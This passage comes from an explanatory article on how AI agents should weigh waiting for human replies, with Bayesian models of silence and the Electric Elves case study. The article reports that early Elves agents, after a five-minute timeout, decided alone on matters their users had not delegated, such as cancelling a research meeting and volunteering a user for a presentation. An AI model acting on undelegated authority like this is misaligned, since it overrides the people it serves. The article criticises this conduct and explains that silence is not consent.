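| 4 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 14% | 13 | 6 |
| 20 | 8% | 23 | 10 |

If the agent knew that $a$ was one half, the chance of an answer in the next period would stay at 50% and the expected further wait would stay at two periods. When $a$ is unknown, each period without an answer adds one period to the expected further wait. This is an epistemic Lindy effect of the kind Ord described.

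How much the agent learns from silence depends on how uncertain it was at the start. An agent that has dealt with the person many times might start with a Beta(20,20) prior, which is also centred on one half but is much narrower. After ten silent periods, it would still put the probability of a reply in the next period at 40%, and its expected further wait would have risen only from 2.1 periods to 2.6. With a Beta(1,1) prior, in which every value of $a$ is equally likely, the expected further wait is infinite from the start, because the prior gives too much weight to values of $a$ near zero.

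Learning from silence also changes when the agent should search. Let $h$ be the chance of a reply in the next period. If the agent searches now instead of one period later, then with probability $q(k)$ it saves a period of delay and possibly an answer, worth $w + h\eta$ on average. The drawback is that the reply might have come in the next period and made the search unnecessary, which has an expected cost of $hc$. So the agent should search now if

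$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{h}\right) > c.$$

When the agent knows $a$, $h$ equals $a$, which gives Wang and colleagues' condition. When it has to learn $a$, $h$ falls as the silence continues, and searching becomes more worthwhile. In the example from the table of searches, an agent with a pending question and a known $a$ of one half stops for good after five failed searches. An agent with the Beta(2,2) prior searches in each of the first six silent periods, pauses, and searches again in the 12th and, if that fails, in the 29th. The later searches are very unlikely to succeed, but by then a reply in the next period is also unlikely.

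These formulas treat the periods as independent once $a$ is known. But Wang and colleagues note that real availability comes in sessions, in which people check in, answer several questions and stay available for a while. The agent should also leave out nights and other periods when the person couldn't plausibly have answered. If several agents share the person, one question may go unanswered because the person is answering another, so the agents should pool what they know.

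### Time limits in the Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California faced these problems in Electric Elves, a system they used themselves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, which gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday. Between June and December 2000, ten people used these agents heavily to reschedule meetings, find presenters and order lunch.

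In an early version, an agent that had left a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues turned up to meetings and waited for someone who had not yet told their agent whether they would come. The developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent decided alone. This worked better on the whole but led to some serious mistakes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its time limit ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

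The developers replaced the fixed limit with plans that specify who may decide, for how long, and what the agent can do to gain time, such as moving a meeting by 15 minutes. The best plan depends on how good the agent's own decision would be, how much harm a delay would do, and how quickly the user is likely to reply. The developers assumed an average reply time of five minutes for a user at their workstation, an hour for one with a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation.

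Scerri and colleagues assumed a constant chance of a reply in each situation, which is the memoryless case. They show that if the harm from delay doesn't accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. Most of their plans end with the agent deciding because the researchers assumed that this harm grows exponentially, as it might when a room full of people is waiting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's score was 14.8 if the agent decided immediately, −277 if it waited forever, and 41.9 if it asked and later decided alone.

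Their model also shows that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. A very likely reply will probably come soon anyway, and extra time spent waiting for a very unlikely one will probably be wasted. So when silence lowers the chance of a reply, an agent will usually gain less by postponing again after a long silence.

The developers report that none of the serious mistakes recurred after the change. This is their own assessment of a system with few users. The new version also differed from the old one in many ways, so the result doesn't show which part of the design helped. Users could also forbid their agents from deciding alone in particular situations, such as just before a meeting, regardless of the model's recommendation.

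### Continuing work with the question open

An agent that stops waiting doesn't have to withdraw its question. The giving-up rule determines how long a pending question should hold up other work. Once the agent is working again, leaving the question open does little harm.

In the time-zone case, the agent could make the time zone a setting in the sales report, choose a value, label it as provisional and carry on. Under the email fit, an agent that has waited a day still has an 83% chance of getting the answer within another week. If the answer comes late, the agent would then only have to change that setting instead of restarting the project. This works because the agent is allowed to choose a provisional value and the choice is easy to undo.

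Keeping a question open has drawbacks. The person may spend time on a question that no longer matters, so the agent should withdraw the question as soon as it finds the answer elsewhere. A late answer may also be out of date. If a manager takes three days to approve a server restart, someone else may have repaired the server by then. The agent should check that the situation hasn't changed before acting on a late answer.

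An agent deciding how long to wait for help would ideally use records of how people answer agents. Such records often leave out requests that never got an answer. For example, *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) measures the median time to the first reviewer comment on pull requests written by coding agents, but only for the 7,408 that received feedback. An agent would also need to know what share received none.

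### Silence and consent

An agent never gains permission to do what it asked about just because a reply has become unlikely. In A2H, actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or transferring money, require a person's approval, and the expected reply is either "allow" or "deny", so silence doesn't count as either. An agent that gives up waiting for approval can ask someone else with the authority to decide, do something it already has permission to do, or leave the action undone.

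The early version of Electric Elves blurred this distinction. Its time limit was a reasonable way to keep people from waiting in a meeting room, but it also gave the agent authority over decisions that the user had not delegated. Sometimes a user agrees to such an arrangement in advance, for example by telling the agent to order the usual lunch if they haven't answered by eleven. The user then consented by giving that instruction, and the silence only meets its condition.

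Silence isn't necessarily even evidence that the person would approve. Suppose that someone approves 80% of an agent's requests. If approvals and refusals take equally long, the chance that an unanswered request would be approved stays at 80%. But approving may take one click, while refusing requires an explanation. If 20% of approvals and 60% of refusals are still outstanding after an hour, the chance that the person would approve has dropped to

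$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 57\%.$$

Even if the chance were 99%, it would be a prediction of what the person would say, and the agent would still lack permission.

People may also give less thought to a request for approval when an agent keeps repeating it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier work showing that people often pay little attention to permission prompts. An agent that keeps sending reminders might eventually get approval from someone who hasn't read the request. One reminder that states exactly what the agent is asking to do and what will happen if nobody answers is more likely to get a considered decision.
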